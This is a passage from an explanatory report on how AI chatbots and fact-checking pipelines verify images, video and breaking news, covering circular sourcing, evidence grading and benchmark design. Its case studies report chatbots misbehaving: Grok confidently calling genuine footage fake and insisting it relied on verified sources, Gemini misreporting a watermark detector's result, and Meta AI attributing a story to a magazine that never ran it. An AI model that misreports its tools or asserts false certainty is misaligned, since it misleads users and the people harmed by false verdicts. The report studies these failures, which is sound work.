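The smaller models largely ignored the note that the reports had one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it completely when the reports were identical, but still accepted 36% of the statements when they were worded differently. None of these models is current, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models it tested discounted exact repetition to some extent, so rewording is probably the more serious problem. In another test, with real articles, grouping suspected copies and showing phi4 only one report from each group cut the share of rewritten false claims it accepted from at least 57% to 14%. The share was 34% when the rewriter had added invented details.

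A claim can also seem to be confirmed by sources that derive from it, which is called circular sourcing. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the clip shows the town hall, and it answers yes based on the caption. The user posts a screenshot of the answer, a local website reports that AI has confirmed the location, and a second chatbot cites the website. The analyst now has a caption, two AI answers and an article, but the answers and the article all derive from the caption. They could exist just as easily if the caption were wrong, so they add almost no evidence.

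An analyst can find such a loop by following each page's sources back to first-hand evidence, such as a witness or an original file. If the trail leads back to the clip, its caption or an AI answer about it, the page is not corroboration. Searching for the caption's exact words mainly finds pages that repeat it, so the analyst should also search in neutral terms, such as the town's name and "flood damage", and look for evidence that would contradict the caption. People can also fill the search results deliberately. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that coordinated web publishing can influence both the evidence that AI answer systems retrieve and the claims they endorse.

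Asking a second AI is only a partial safeguard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are correlated, particularly among accurate models and those from the same developer. If two models use the same search results, they also share any errors in those results. Their agreement can still be useful if it has been measured on labelled items, as with groups of detectors, but it isn't equivalent to confirmation from a second independent source.

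### Curated evidence compared with better models and open search

A model can't weigh sources well if it never finds the right ones. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they didn't have enough information. The main measure, macro F1, scores how completely and precisely a model uses each rating, then averages those scores. A perfect score is 1.

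Standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory. The researchers then measured three kinds of help:

| Help given | Change in macro F1 |
|---|---|
| A model trained to reason at length | About +0.06 where it helped, −0.03 in one case |
| Web search | +0.50 for GPT-4o, +0.35 for GPT-4o mini, a fall for two Gemini models |
| Summaries of PolitiFact articles, for standard models | +0.26 to +0.66 |
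| The same summaries, for GPT models that already had search | +0.16 for GPT-4o, +0.24 for GPT-4o mini |

The summaries raised scores by 233% on average, and the best score was 0.90. But the models were mostly looking up a published answer, because each summary included PolitiFact's rating and the article about the claim being tested was among the top three retrieved 96% of the time. The two GPT search models did some of this too, since they linked to PolitiFact's article on the same claim in 44% and 46% of their answers.

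DeVerna and colleagues show that a database of past fact-checks is very useful for claims that circulate again. Their test provides little evidence about new claims that nobody has checked, or about cases where sources conflict. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores may not hold for current ones.

*RW-Post* comes closer to testing judgment, because it gives models the evidence that Snopes fact-checkers linked to but not their verdict. GPT-4o-mini correctly classified 34.5% of claims as true, false or unproven when given only a social media post and its image, and 83.8% when given the linked evidence as well. That evidence was still easier to use than what an analyst would find alone, because the fact-checkers had already selected it to support a conclusion. Adding the evidence to the post's text also lowered the share of "unproven" claims that the model recognised,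 from 49% to 31%.

### How multimodal fact-checking pipelines work

A pipeline breaks verification into stages and has a model or tool carry out each one. AgentFact, the system published with *RW-Post* in May 2026, works as follows:

1. A model splits the claim into statements to verify and lists what to search for.
2. It writes web queries, summarises the relevant results, and labels each source as reliable, unreliable, satirical or uncertain.
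3. It runs a reverse image search and sorts the results into near-duplicates, other pictures of the same event, and unrelated pictures. It compares the first two groups with the post to look for edits and false captions, and also runs a detector.
4. It selects the useful evidence and gives a verdict with a confidence from 1 to 5. If confidence is low or the claim remains unverified, it plans another search.
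5. It writes an explanation that cites each piece of evidence by number.

The sorting in the third step matters because a near-duplicate can expose a false caption, but only a different picture of the same event can corroborate the first. However, no step groups web pages that share an origin, so five reprints of one agency story could be counted as five sources.

AgentFact classified 57.8% of the claims correctly, compared with 46.5% and 42.1% for two earlier pipelines using the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, and the same web search service. Its score was still 26 percentage points below the model's score when given the fact-checkers' evidence. On a separate test of real photographs with mismatched captions, AgentFact was right 59.7% of the time, while a system trained for that task reached 86.5%.

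A correct verdict can also rest on irrelevant evidence. AgentFact correctly rejected a claim that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians about to be executed in China, but cited a page of stock photographs of death-row inmates. The fact-checkers had found the original caption, which described a sentencing rally for convicted criminals in Wenzhou in 2004.

*AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026) describes a simpler pipeline. It retrieves seven passages from a supplied collection of web text and up to nine pages from a reverse image search, then makes one call to GPT-5.1 to produce the evidence, verdict and reasons. That call costs about 1.3 cents per claim. The pipeline discards image-search pages published after the claim, which blocks some circular sourcing. In a live event, this rule would also discard good evidence, such as a photograph of the mud line on the town hall, taken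 the next morning.

Ullrich and Drchal's system came third in a competition that Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*. A system's verdict counted only if it had also found enough of the evidence that human annotators had used. On 352 test claims, the organisers' basic pipeline scored 11.4%, Ullrich and Drchal's system 34.7%, and the winner, HUMANE, 54.6%. HUMANE had improved the supplied evidence by using an automated browser to recover pages that the original software had failed to read.

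Every system did badly on the roughly 21 claims with too little evidence to reach a verdict. The top three scored 0%, 5% and 14% on these, and the basic pipeline scored 19%. Refuted claims made up 78% of the test, so a system could do well overall while rarely withholding judgment correctly.

Adding another signal can make a fact-checking pipeline worse. *Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which one model gathers evidence with search and image tools, two more generate arguments for and against the claim, and a fourth produces the verdict. Adding a deepfake detector's result lowered the F1 score from 0.81 to 0.74 on one test set and from 0.55 to 0.51 on another. Many of the false items were genuine pictures with misleading text, so a detector result of "real" was misleading evidence for the claim. It would be safer to record the detector's result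 as evidence about the image's origin and keep it out of the judgment on the caption.

### The Berkeley Protocol and the Admiralty scale

Human investigators have rules for some of the problems these pipelines still have. The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, published in 2020 by the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office, sets standards for handling online material that may become evidence of serious crimes. Investigators save the web address, the page, the media file and the context it appeared in, record when and how they collected the material, and compute a hash so they can later show that the file hasn't changed. They then examine the source, the file's technical features and its content, keeping more than one hypothesis open.

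An AI analyst that kept such a record would make its work much easier to check. A reviewer could see whether the analyst had run a reverse image search, and could trace two articles back to the same upload. Matching hashes would also reveal exact copies, though not resized ones. But the protocol provides no numerical way to combine evidence, such as likelihood ratios. It also suits months-long investigations better than a newsroom that has ten minutes, and it predates today's generators.

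The Admiralty scale, which NATO and many police and intelligence services use in some form, is much quicker to apply. It grades the source's reliability from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if reliability cannot be judged. It separately grades the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if its truth cannot be judged.

Suppose the local paper reposts the anonymous flood clip. The paper might deserve a B for its own reporting, but the source of the clip is the unknown uploader, who gets an F. If the river authority's gauge and a council engineer both confirm that water reached the hall, the analyst can raise the information's grade to 1 and leave the uploader at F. If a chatbot reports only "90% confident", readers can't distinguish the reliability of the source from the credibility of the information. Separate grades also let an analyst record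 that a known forger posted a generated picture of a flood that really happened.

The scale includes no test for whether the confirming sources are independent, and its grades have no fixed probabilities. An organisation could estimate these probabilities by recording how often items with each grade turn out to be true. A model would also have to avoid counting corroboration twice. If the gauge reading has already raised the clip's information grade to 1, the model shouldn't count the reading again as support for the same claim. It should store the grade with a list of the items that justified it.

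## Recorded failures of chatbots asked to verify breaking news

People rarely check the source of a dramatic clip in their feed, and many ask a chatbot about it instead. They especially ask Grok, which is built into X and replies publicly under the post. According to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, mentions of Grok rose from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million on 28 February 2026, when the US and Israel began striking Iran. On 5 March, X's owner, Elon Musk, encouraged users to fact-check any post with Grok.

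Journalists and fact-checkers have documented many wrong answers by chatbots. They had little reason to write up the correct ones, so their cases are better evidence of how chatbots fail than of how often they fail.

### Full Fact's trial

In February 2026, Full Fact began testing chatbots on claims it was about to debunk. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask, and the charity put it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). It asked again after publishing its article. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. The table sorts the 33 by type and shows how many persisted in at least one model.

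| Type of error | Before publication | Persisted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or fictional scene accepted as real | 16 | 3 | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window |
| Genuine footage called AI-generated | 1 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 2020 market fire in the UAE |
| Genuine footage given the wrong place, date or event | 10 | 1 | Grok and two Gemini models placed a Russian gas explosion in Belfast |
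| False statement about a document or written claim | 6 | 0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash attributed invented statements to City of York Council |

Grok had attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the quotation but made a new error, the sixth after publication, by denying that he was the mayor.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistake about the market fire is easy to overlook because it leads to a partly correct conclusion. A user who believed Gemini would rightly reject the false caption but might also dismiss the original 2020 footage as fake.

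Many answers improved after Full Fact published its article, often because the model cited it. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected itself. Like the models given PolitiFact summaries, they were probably looking up a published answer.

Full Fact did not publish how many questions it asked or how many answers were correct, so the error rate can't be calculated from its 39 errors. That count also treats several models' mistakes about one claim as a single error. Counting each model's mistakes separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication. If Full Fact had asked five models about 50 claims, 60 wrong answers out of 250 would be an error rate of 24%, but with 300 claims the rate would be 4%.

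The mix of errors also depends on the questions. Fact-checkers mostly examine false claims, so the models had many chances to accept a fake and few to reject a genuine, correctly captioned picture. The count of 16 to 1 is therefore weak evidence about the models' response bias. Comparing models is safer if they all received the same questions. Grok was wrong in 23 of the 33 cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10, ChatGPT in 9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7.

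OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact had used their programming interfaces (APIs), which OpenAI said did not reproduce the typical ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also said it mattered that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. X did not respond.

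The objection about links is the strongest. A model that can't open a link can only guess from the surrounding text, which might explain why one model described an AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan as the back of a bus and another described it as a car boot sale. But people do ask chatbots about links, and a model that can't load the picture should decline to identify it. Google's retest is less persuasive because it came after Full Fact contacted the company, when debunks of many of the claims were already online. The age of the older Gemini models also doesn't explain the mistakes of 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact says belonged to Google's most recent generation.

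### One fire in Glasgow

On 8 March 2026, a large fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central station. According to RTÉ, a verified Turkish-language account posted a video of the fire that day and described it as "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. X already had a warning about the false location, but only some users could see it.

When users asked Grok about the video, it replied that firefighters were tackling a blaze in a Tel Aviv building and that the scene was consistent with reports of missile debris. It later said the video showed a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024. This removed the mistaken link to the war, but the city was still wrong.

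Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that when another user asked about a genuine photograph of the same fire, Grok repeatedly answered that AI had generated it. Grok had thus accepted a false caption on genuine footage and rejected a genuine photograph as synthetic, although both showed the same building on fire.

Full Fact settled both questions with ordinary verification methods. It matched the video to a Vyro Media clip that the BBC had also used. It located the photograph on a street near the station and compared its details with other images from the scene. Grok later posted an apology for misidentifying the video.

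In Full Fact's trial, ChatGPT also misidentified the video, attributing it to the Israeli outlet N12 and placing it on a street in Tel Aviv on 26 October 2024. A Gemini model also dated it to October 2024, so three chatbots from different companies had connected a new Scottish fire with 2024. They may have found the same misleading page, or one may have repeated another's public answer. A user who treated their agreement as independent confirmation would have become more confident in a false date.

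A chatbot can correctly reject a caption and then invent a wrong one. When NPR (2025) asked about a picture supposedly from the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said it came from elsewhere, but attributed it to the wrong military operations. Evidence that a picture isn't from the current war is not enough to show which earlier operation it came from.

### Grok in two wars with Iran

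For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, the Digital Forensic Research Lab collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025 and used GPT-4.1 to identify nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of those concerned misinformation and verification.

One AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, had over 6.8 million views. Its uploader challenged people to check it with Grok, which told him it was probably fabricated. Users kept asking, and Grok replied 312 times in all. Before a community note (a correction written by X users) appeared under the post, 31% of the replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% confirmed the damage but named a different airport. Grok sometimes gave contradictory answers within the same minute, and some replies cited lettering that wasn't in the video.

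This inconsistency helps anyone who wants a particular answer. If each reply had an independent 31% chance of confirming the video, someone who asked three times would have a 67% chance of getting at least one confirmation to share. Replies to repeated questions aren't fully independent, but one screenshot of a chatbot's verdict is still weak evidence of what it usually answers.

Grok began citing the community note within about a minute of the earliest sign that the note was visible, and cited it 67 times. Grok's accuracy improved, although it still sometimes described the video as real. It did much better on a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, consistently answering in more than 170 replies that it couldn't verify the claim.

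A second AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok called it authentic and cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN, which had reported on real Iranian strikes. The reports were good evidence that strikes had taken place, but not that the video was real footage. An AI overview in Google Lens made a similar mistake in November 2025, after a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon in England. It called an AI-generated picture a still from a BBC report and linked to a BBC article about the attack, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery* (2025).

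Newer chatbots still misjudge altered images. In September 2026, someone altered a Getty photograph of a White House state dinner so that Musk appeared to be balancing cutlery on his finger. *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass* (Novak, 2026) reports that Grok was "sure" the picture was real because the people, clothing and room matched the documented event. Those details matched because they came from a real photograph of it. ChatGPT and Gemini identified the picture as fake, and Microsoft's Copilot answered that there wasn't enough evidence. Comparing the picture with Getty's original would have revealed the alteration.

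*Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, a review of the 2026 war by the fact-checking group Factnameh, found many cases in which Grok attributed genuine footage to the wrong country. On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab in southern Iran, killing at least 160 people. Grok attributed videos of the aftermath to a 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and a picture of the victims' graves to Jakarta. RTÉ cites a report by the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat that Grok attributed footage from Minab to a 2021 attack in Kabul. These answers were especially damaging because some users were already claiming that the strike had never happened.

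Grok also gave inconsistent answers in Persian and English, according to Factnameh, though Factnameh's worked example compares English and Arabic. When users asked about an AI-generated video of missiles falling like rain, Grok gave a different wrong answer in each language. In English, it described the video as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and supplied a date, while in Arabic it connected the video with Gaza and said it had nothing to do with Iran.

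Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what a picture shows partly from the words of the question. Searches in different languages may also return different posts. He recommends asking only about visible details, such as lettering, flags or parts too blurred to identify, and avoiding "Is this real?" That should reduce guessing, but Grok can misread visible details too. In one picture, it read "Death to Israel" on a missile whose message was actually about the victims of Epstein's island.

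Grok's answers improved when it could find Factnameh's work. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok later used Factnameh's findings to answer questions about AI-generated content. As in Full Fact's trial, people had to do the checking first.

### Genuine footage dismissed as fake or old

After Israeli strikes in Tehran in March 2026, a real video showed lines of fire burning in drainage canals beside a boulevard. Grok attributed it to a 2017 wildfire in California. RTÉ reports that users added corrections and supplied footage of the California fire for comparison. X's head of product also told Grok to revise its answer to match the community note. Grok replied that the strikes on Tehran's oil depots were real, but that this video didn't show them. It dismissed the Persian signs in the video as edits. This made the error hard to correct, because Grok treated evidence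 that the video came from Tehran as a sign of manipulation.

On 15 March, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu responded to rumours that he was dead by posting a video of himself buying coffee. NDTV quotes Grok as "100 per cent sure" that the video was a deepfake. Grok's reasons were that the scene was implausible and that nobody had reported such an event. But a lack of earlier reports is almost no evidence against a clip posted the same day. Reuters' *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (2026) describes a better check, comparing the café's interior with existing pictures of it. According to NDTV, Grok then described another Netanyahu video, with the US ambassador, as satirical AI content.

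False rejection can also harm the people who share or appear in a picture. In August 2025, the AFP photographer Omar al-Qattaa photographed Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old girl in Gaza City. Grok misidentified the picture as one of a child in Yemen in 2018. People then publicly accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation because he had shared it. When users challenged the answer, Grok replied that it relied on verified sources, and it repeated the error the next day. The Tow Center's test of ten press photographs showed that other chatbots also reject genuine pictures.

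### When a chatbot misreports a detector

A chatbot connected to a watermark detector should be better at identifying AI-generated images than one that relies on how they look. In December 2025, after a gunman and his son killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Australia, an AI-generated image seemed to show fake blood being applied to one of the wounded. Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged* reports that Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot all called it a real photograph. Gemini, which could check for Google's SynthID watermark, found one.

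But the chatbot has to report the detector's result correctly. In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, a cabinet secretary had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes three attempts to check the crying version with Gemini:

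1. Gemini reported that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in it, and The Intercept published the result.
2. Asked again, Gemini didn't mention SynthID. It called the picture an authentic photograph and described Levy Armstrong as stoic.
3. Less than an hour later, Gemini reported that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI.

Google could not reproduce the first result and did not explain the difference. The Intercept had no separate detector to consult, so it couldn't tell whether the first answer was a false alarm or the third a miss. It was unclear whose software had altered the picture, but there was good evidence that it had been altered. The earlier picture showed a different expression, Levy Armstrong's lawyer had been present and said she wasn't crying, and the White House called its version a meme.

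In July 2026, the fact-checking site Lead Stories found a more regular fault in Gemini, which repeated its first answer about a watermark when asked about a second file in the same chat. Schenk's *Warning* describes four chats, each with one AI-generated file and one that he had recorded himself. He tried both orders with photographs and with videos, and asked about the watermark after each upload. Gemini's second answer was wrong in all four chats. Each time, an on-screen message indicated that Gemini was contacting a detection tool. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

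This fault probably doesn't explain The Intercept's results, because Gemini distinguished between altered and original files in the same chat during the publication's first test. Both cases show that an analyst who sees a tool run still needs the detector's own output, matched to the right file and preferably from a standalone tool.

Even rare reporting errors can greatly weaken a strong signal. Suppose, as in the earlier watermark example, that a detector finds a mark in 40% of invented pictures and 0.1% of genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of 400. If the chatbot reports a mark in 2% of the cases where the detector found none, it would report marks in about 41% of invented pictures and 2.1% of genuine ones. The ratio falls to about 20. For a picture with a 20% prior probability of being invented, a reported watermark then raises that probability to 83% instead of 99%.

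### Denying events after the training data ends

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Hours later, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen," and Perplexity suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot got it right.

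The ChatGPT model's training data ended in September 2024, so it would contain no report of the capture whether or not the capture later happened. The model's lack of knowledge was therefore no evidence either way. It should have searched or said it didn't know.

Wired called such answers expected behaviour for models with old training data. The Tow Center disagreed, because ChatGPT answered the same question correctly on 5 January after searching the web. OpenAI probably did not retrain the model in two days, so the fault was more likely in the software that decides when to search. Perplexity gave a related explanation, saying its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which may have led it to use less computing power on the answer. The Tow Center argues that a company that advertises current answers should treat a failure to search as a product defect.

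Old training data can still cause errors when a model doesn't search. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o, now an old model, judged 70% of claims from before 2024 correctly but only 49% of more recent ones. The newer claims may also have been harder, so missing knowledge may not explain the whole drop. A model that doesn't know about a new event may treat it as impossible and call genuine images or video of it fake.

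### Better results on state propaganda

Chatbots did much better in a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that in mid-July NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude two questions about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed that the story was true. The chatbots had web access and, on average, debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

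NPR's standard was fairly strict. An answer had to challenge the falsehood at the beginning, analyse the premise or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to a real French magazine that had never published it, and warned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Google objected that many "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare in normal use.

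The good results don't contradict Full Fact's, because the tasks were very different.

| | Full Fact | NPR and NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Mostly pictures and video | Written questions about false narratives |
| Timing | Just before a fact-check appeared, and again afterwards | Up to about seven months after a narrative first appeared |
| Access | APIs, with links to social media posts | Chatbots with web access |
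| Published result | Errors only | Share of answers that debunked the narrative |

Timing may matter most. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful, as tends to be the case in the first hours of an event. NPR also found that chatbots challenged the falsehoods more often than the first page of search results did. Someone investigating a rumour that has circulated for weeks may therefore do well to start with a chatbot, but that finding doesn't extend to an unfamiliar video that has just been posted.

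All 15 narratives were false, so the test couldn't show whether a chatbot also denies true events, as ChatGPT did with Maduro's capture. Not every failure it counted was a chatbot accepting a falsehood, either. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a separate NewsGuard audit, found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time and seven Chinese ones 53%. The Chinese chatbots did worse mainly because they declined to answer. A refusal leaves the user without a correction, but it is a different error from confirming the falsehood.

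## Test designs for AI analysts

Neither Full Fact's trial nor the NPR and NewsGuard test could show how often a chatbot is right about the mix of genuine and false material people bring it. Researchers have built larger tests that contain both kinds of material, but a high score on one can still be a poor predictor of accuracy in real use.

### How a good score can mislead

Many tests give real and fake items equal weight, which hides failures that matter when fakes are rare. Suppose one system flags 99% of fakes and 19% of real items, while another flags 81% of fakes and 1% of real items. Both would score 90% on a test with equal weights. In a stream of 10,000 items with 100 fakes, the first system would flag 1,980 items, of which 5% would be fake. The second would flag 180, of which 45% would be fake. A test should report the hit rate (the share of fakes flagged) and the false-alarm rate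 (the share of real items flagged) separately, so that users can apply their own base rate. The test set can still have a higher share of fakes than the stream, because at 1% it would contain too few to measure the hit rate.

The real and fake items in a test also need to cover the same mix of subjects. Suppose half the pictures show wars and half show street festivals, and 90% of the war pictures are fake but only 10% of the festival pictures are. A system that called every war picture fake and every festival picture real would be right 90% of the time, even though it rejected every genuine picture of a war.

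Testing on old events lets a system recall the answer instead of working it out, and testing on unprocessed files can make a detector look much better than it is. In RA-Bench, the test of crisis footage, the fine-tuned models detected almost none of the fakes once the clips had been through typical social media processing.

Rankings can depend on which tools the models are given. In the VERITAS test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower error than Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 without search (0.636 against 0.887) but a higher error with search (0.388 against 0.318). A newsroom with web access would have picked the wrong model if it had relied on the results without search.

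A single run can mislead too, because models change some of their answers between runs, as they did in the portrait study by Kim and colleagues. The VERITAS results come from one run per system, so the errors of GPT-5.2 (0.353) and Google's open model Gemma 4 (0.360) are probably too close to rank.

Scoring by accuracy alone also encourages guessing. A test might include 200 items with too little evidence to support an answer, even though the organisers know the truth. A system that guesses will get about 100 right by luck and outrank one that correctly withholds judgment.

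### How VERITAS turns fact-checks into test items

VERITAS deals with several of these problems by adding new claims every quarter, which Rothermel and colleagues have committed to do until at least the end of 2028. Software carries out the whole process:

1. It collects published fact-checks. By the end of March 2026 it had found about 398,000, going back to 2016.
2. It keeps those from members of two professional networks of fact-checkers.
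3. It downloads the full articles, because the standard summary data leaves out the reasons for each rating.
4. It looks for the original post and its pictures or video. More than half the fact-checks drop out here because it can't retrieve any post.
5. Language models rewrite each claim as a self-contained statement that mentions any essential media and doesn't give away the verdict.
6. Four models from different companies read the fact-check and score the claim's properties from −1 to +1, where 0 means "not enough information". The software averages their scores and drops claims on which they disagree widely.
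7. Models write corrected versions of many false claims, keeping the same pictures and video, and the software scores these again.

Each quarter has 1,000 claims, half sound and half compromised. Some sound claims are corrected versions of false claims that originally came with the same pictures, which keeps the subjects of the two halves similar. A model could still recognize the corrected claims by their wording. GPT-5.2 may have benefited from this, since its error was 0.577 on 147 sound claims that came directly from fact-checkers and 0.460 on 300 corrected ones. Gemini 3 Pro's errors were nearly equal, at 0.264 and 0.270.

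Human annotators checked the automated labels. They agreed with the labels' overall verdicts in 97.5% of 204 cases, but with the labels' judgments of authenticity in only 73% of 173. Some disagreements came from how authenticity was defined. An unaltered recording of a staged scene counts as authentic in VERITAS, and so can a screenshot of a web page that contains a generated picture. The labels are therefore much better for testing judgments about whether a claim is acceptable than judgments about origin.

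VERITAS also can't fully separate context from claim. If a picture's context is false, the labelling stops, because no later step could change the overall verdict. About 5,700 of the 25,000 claims have no label for whether the statement itself is true. An old flood video posted on a night when the river really flooded would lack this label.

### What current systems score

For the first quarter of 2026, Rothermel and colleagues let each model run up to five web searches per claim and removed pages published after the claim. The table gives the share of correct verdicts and the average squared error, which can range from 0 to 4. DEFAME is a fact-checking pipeline that runs on top of another model.

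| System, with search | Correct | Error | Error on sound claims | Error on compromised claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.6% | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.202 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.5% | 0.275 | 0.371 | 0.173 |
| DEFAME with Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.3% | 0.282 | 0.440 | 0.123 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 86.7% | 0.318 | 0.393 | 0.240 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 0.353 | 0.544 | 0.166 |
| Gemma 4 | 87.2% | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.438 |
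| DEFAME with Gemini 3 Flash | 87.2% | 0.450 | 0.507 | 0.391 |

Gemini 3 Flash got slightly more verdicts right than Claude Opus 4.6 but had a larger error because its mistakes were more extreme. The DEFAME pipeline made both models worse overall. The LOKI pipeline, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had an error of only 0.080 on compromised claims but 3.195 on sound ones, which means it confidently rejected most of the sound claims. Video was harder than still images for most systems. Claude Opus 4.6's error was 0.210 on claims with video and 0.134 on claims with images.

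These models predate the July releases in the portrait study, so the table is more useful for comparing scoring rules than for judging the best current performance.

### Accuracy, Brier score and cost

Two systems with equal accuracy can be very different to work with. Suppose systems A and B each judge 1,000 items and get 900 right. A states 99% confidence every time. B states 98% on 800 items and 58% on the other 200, and is right at those rates. The penalties in the table are invented. In one newsroom, the penalty is 10 points for accepting a fake and 1 point for rejecting a genuine item. In the other, the penalties are reversed.

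| System | False acceptances | False rejections | Brier score | Cost if accepting fakes is worse | Cost if rejecting genuine items is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 0.098 | 280 | 820 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 0.064 | 820 | 280 |

B has the better Brier score, but the first newsroom would lose more by acting on B's verdicts than on A's. The Brier score weights both kinds of error equally, so a test has to report separately how much harm the errors would do. But 84 of B's 100 mistakes are among the 200 items it gave 58% confidence, and a person could recheck those. A's confidence can't be used to pick out items to recheck in this way.

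VERITAS has a real pair like this. Gemma 4 and DEFAME with Gemini 3 Flash were both right 87.2% of the time, but their errors were 0.360 and 0.450, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.090 and 0.113. Gemma 4 did better on sound claims and DEFAME on compromised ones. If their errors on each kind of claim stayed the same, DEFAME would be the better choice only where more than about 83% of claims were compromised.

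Squared error also gives partial credit for doubt. Suppose a system thinks a claim has a 60% chance of being sound. On the VERITAS scale, an answer of +1 would have an average squared error of 1.6, since it would be completely wrong 40% of the time. An answer of 0 would have an error of 1. The best answer is 0.2, which corresponds to 60% and has an average error of 0.96. If scored on plain accuracy, the system would do best to answer +1.

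A logarithmic score penalises overconfidence more heavily than squared error does. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the truth. A wrong answer scores 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%, while the squared errors are 0.98 and 1.00. The difference between 99% and 99.9% matters to an agency that screens thousands of genuine items. But one wrong answer at 100% confidence would make the average score infinite, so the test has to cap the probabilities.

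A test can show whether a system withholds judgment at the right times only if some items call for it. Only 94 of the 25,000 claims in VERITAS have an overall label of "not enough information". If a test gave points for every abstention, a system could score well by never answering. A fairer test would present the same item twice, once with the decisive evidence and once without it. A system would earn credit for withholding only if it also answered correctly when the evidence was there.

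### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a system gets the answer in a way it couldn't in real use, such as from its training data. When Rothermel and colleagues tested models without search on claims from 2020 to 2026, average error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before the models' training data ended to more than 0.8 on later claims. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Later claims more often include video, which is harder, but error also rose on claims with text alone. Each quarter of VERITAS will therefore become less useful as new models train on the fact-checks behind it.

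A model that can search may also find the published fact-check and copy its verdict, much as the models given PolitiFact summaries did. Excluding pages published after the claim blocks that article, but not earlier articles about the same picture. The AI-generated mushroom cloud that Full Fact examined in October 2026 had circulated since 2025, so a strict date filter would still have left a year of pages about it.

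*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 17–29% of claims in tests made up of new claims were still contaminated, because a model could verify them from what it already knew. Contamination raised macro F1 by up to 11 points and distorted the rankings. The paper recommends removing such claims. That makes sense for measuring how well a system investigates something new, but people also recycle old clips, and recognising one is a useful skill. A test could keep these items and report the results on them separately.

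Organisers can check for leakage by asking each question without the picture or search results. If a system still answers correctly and confidently, it either has memorised the case or is using a clue in the question's wording.

### When the evidence is incomplete

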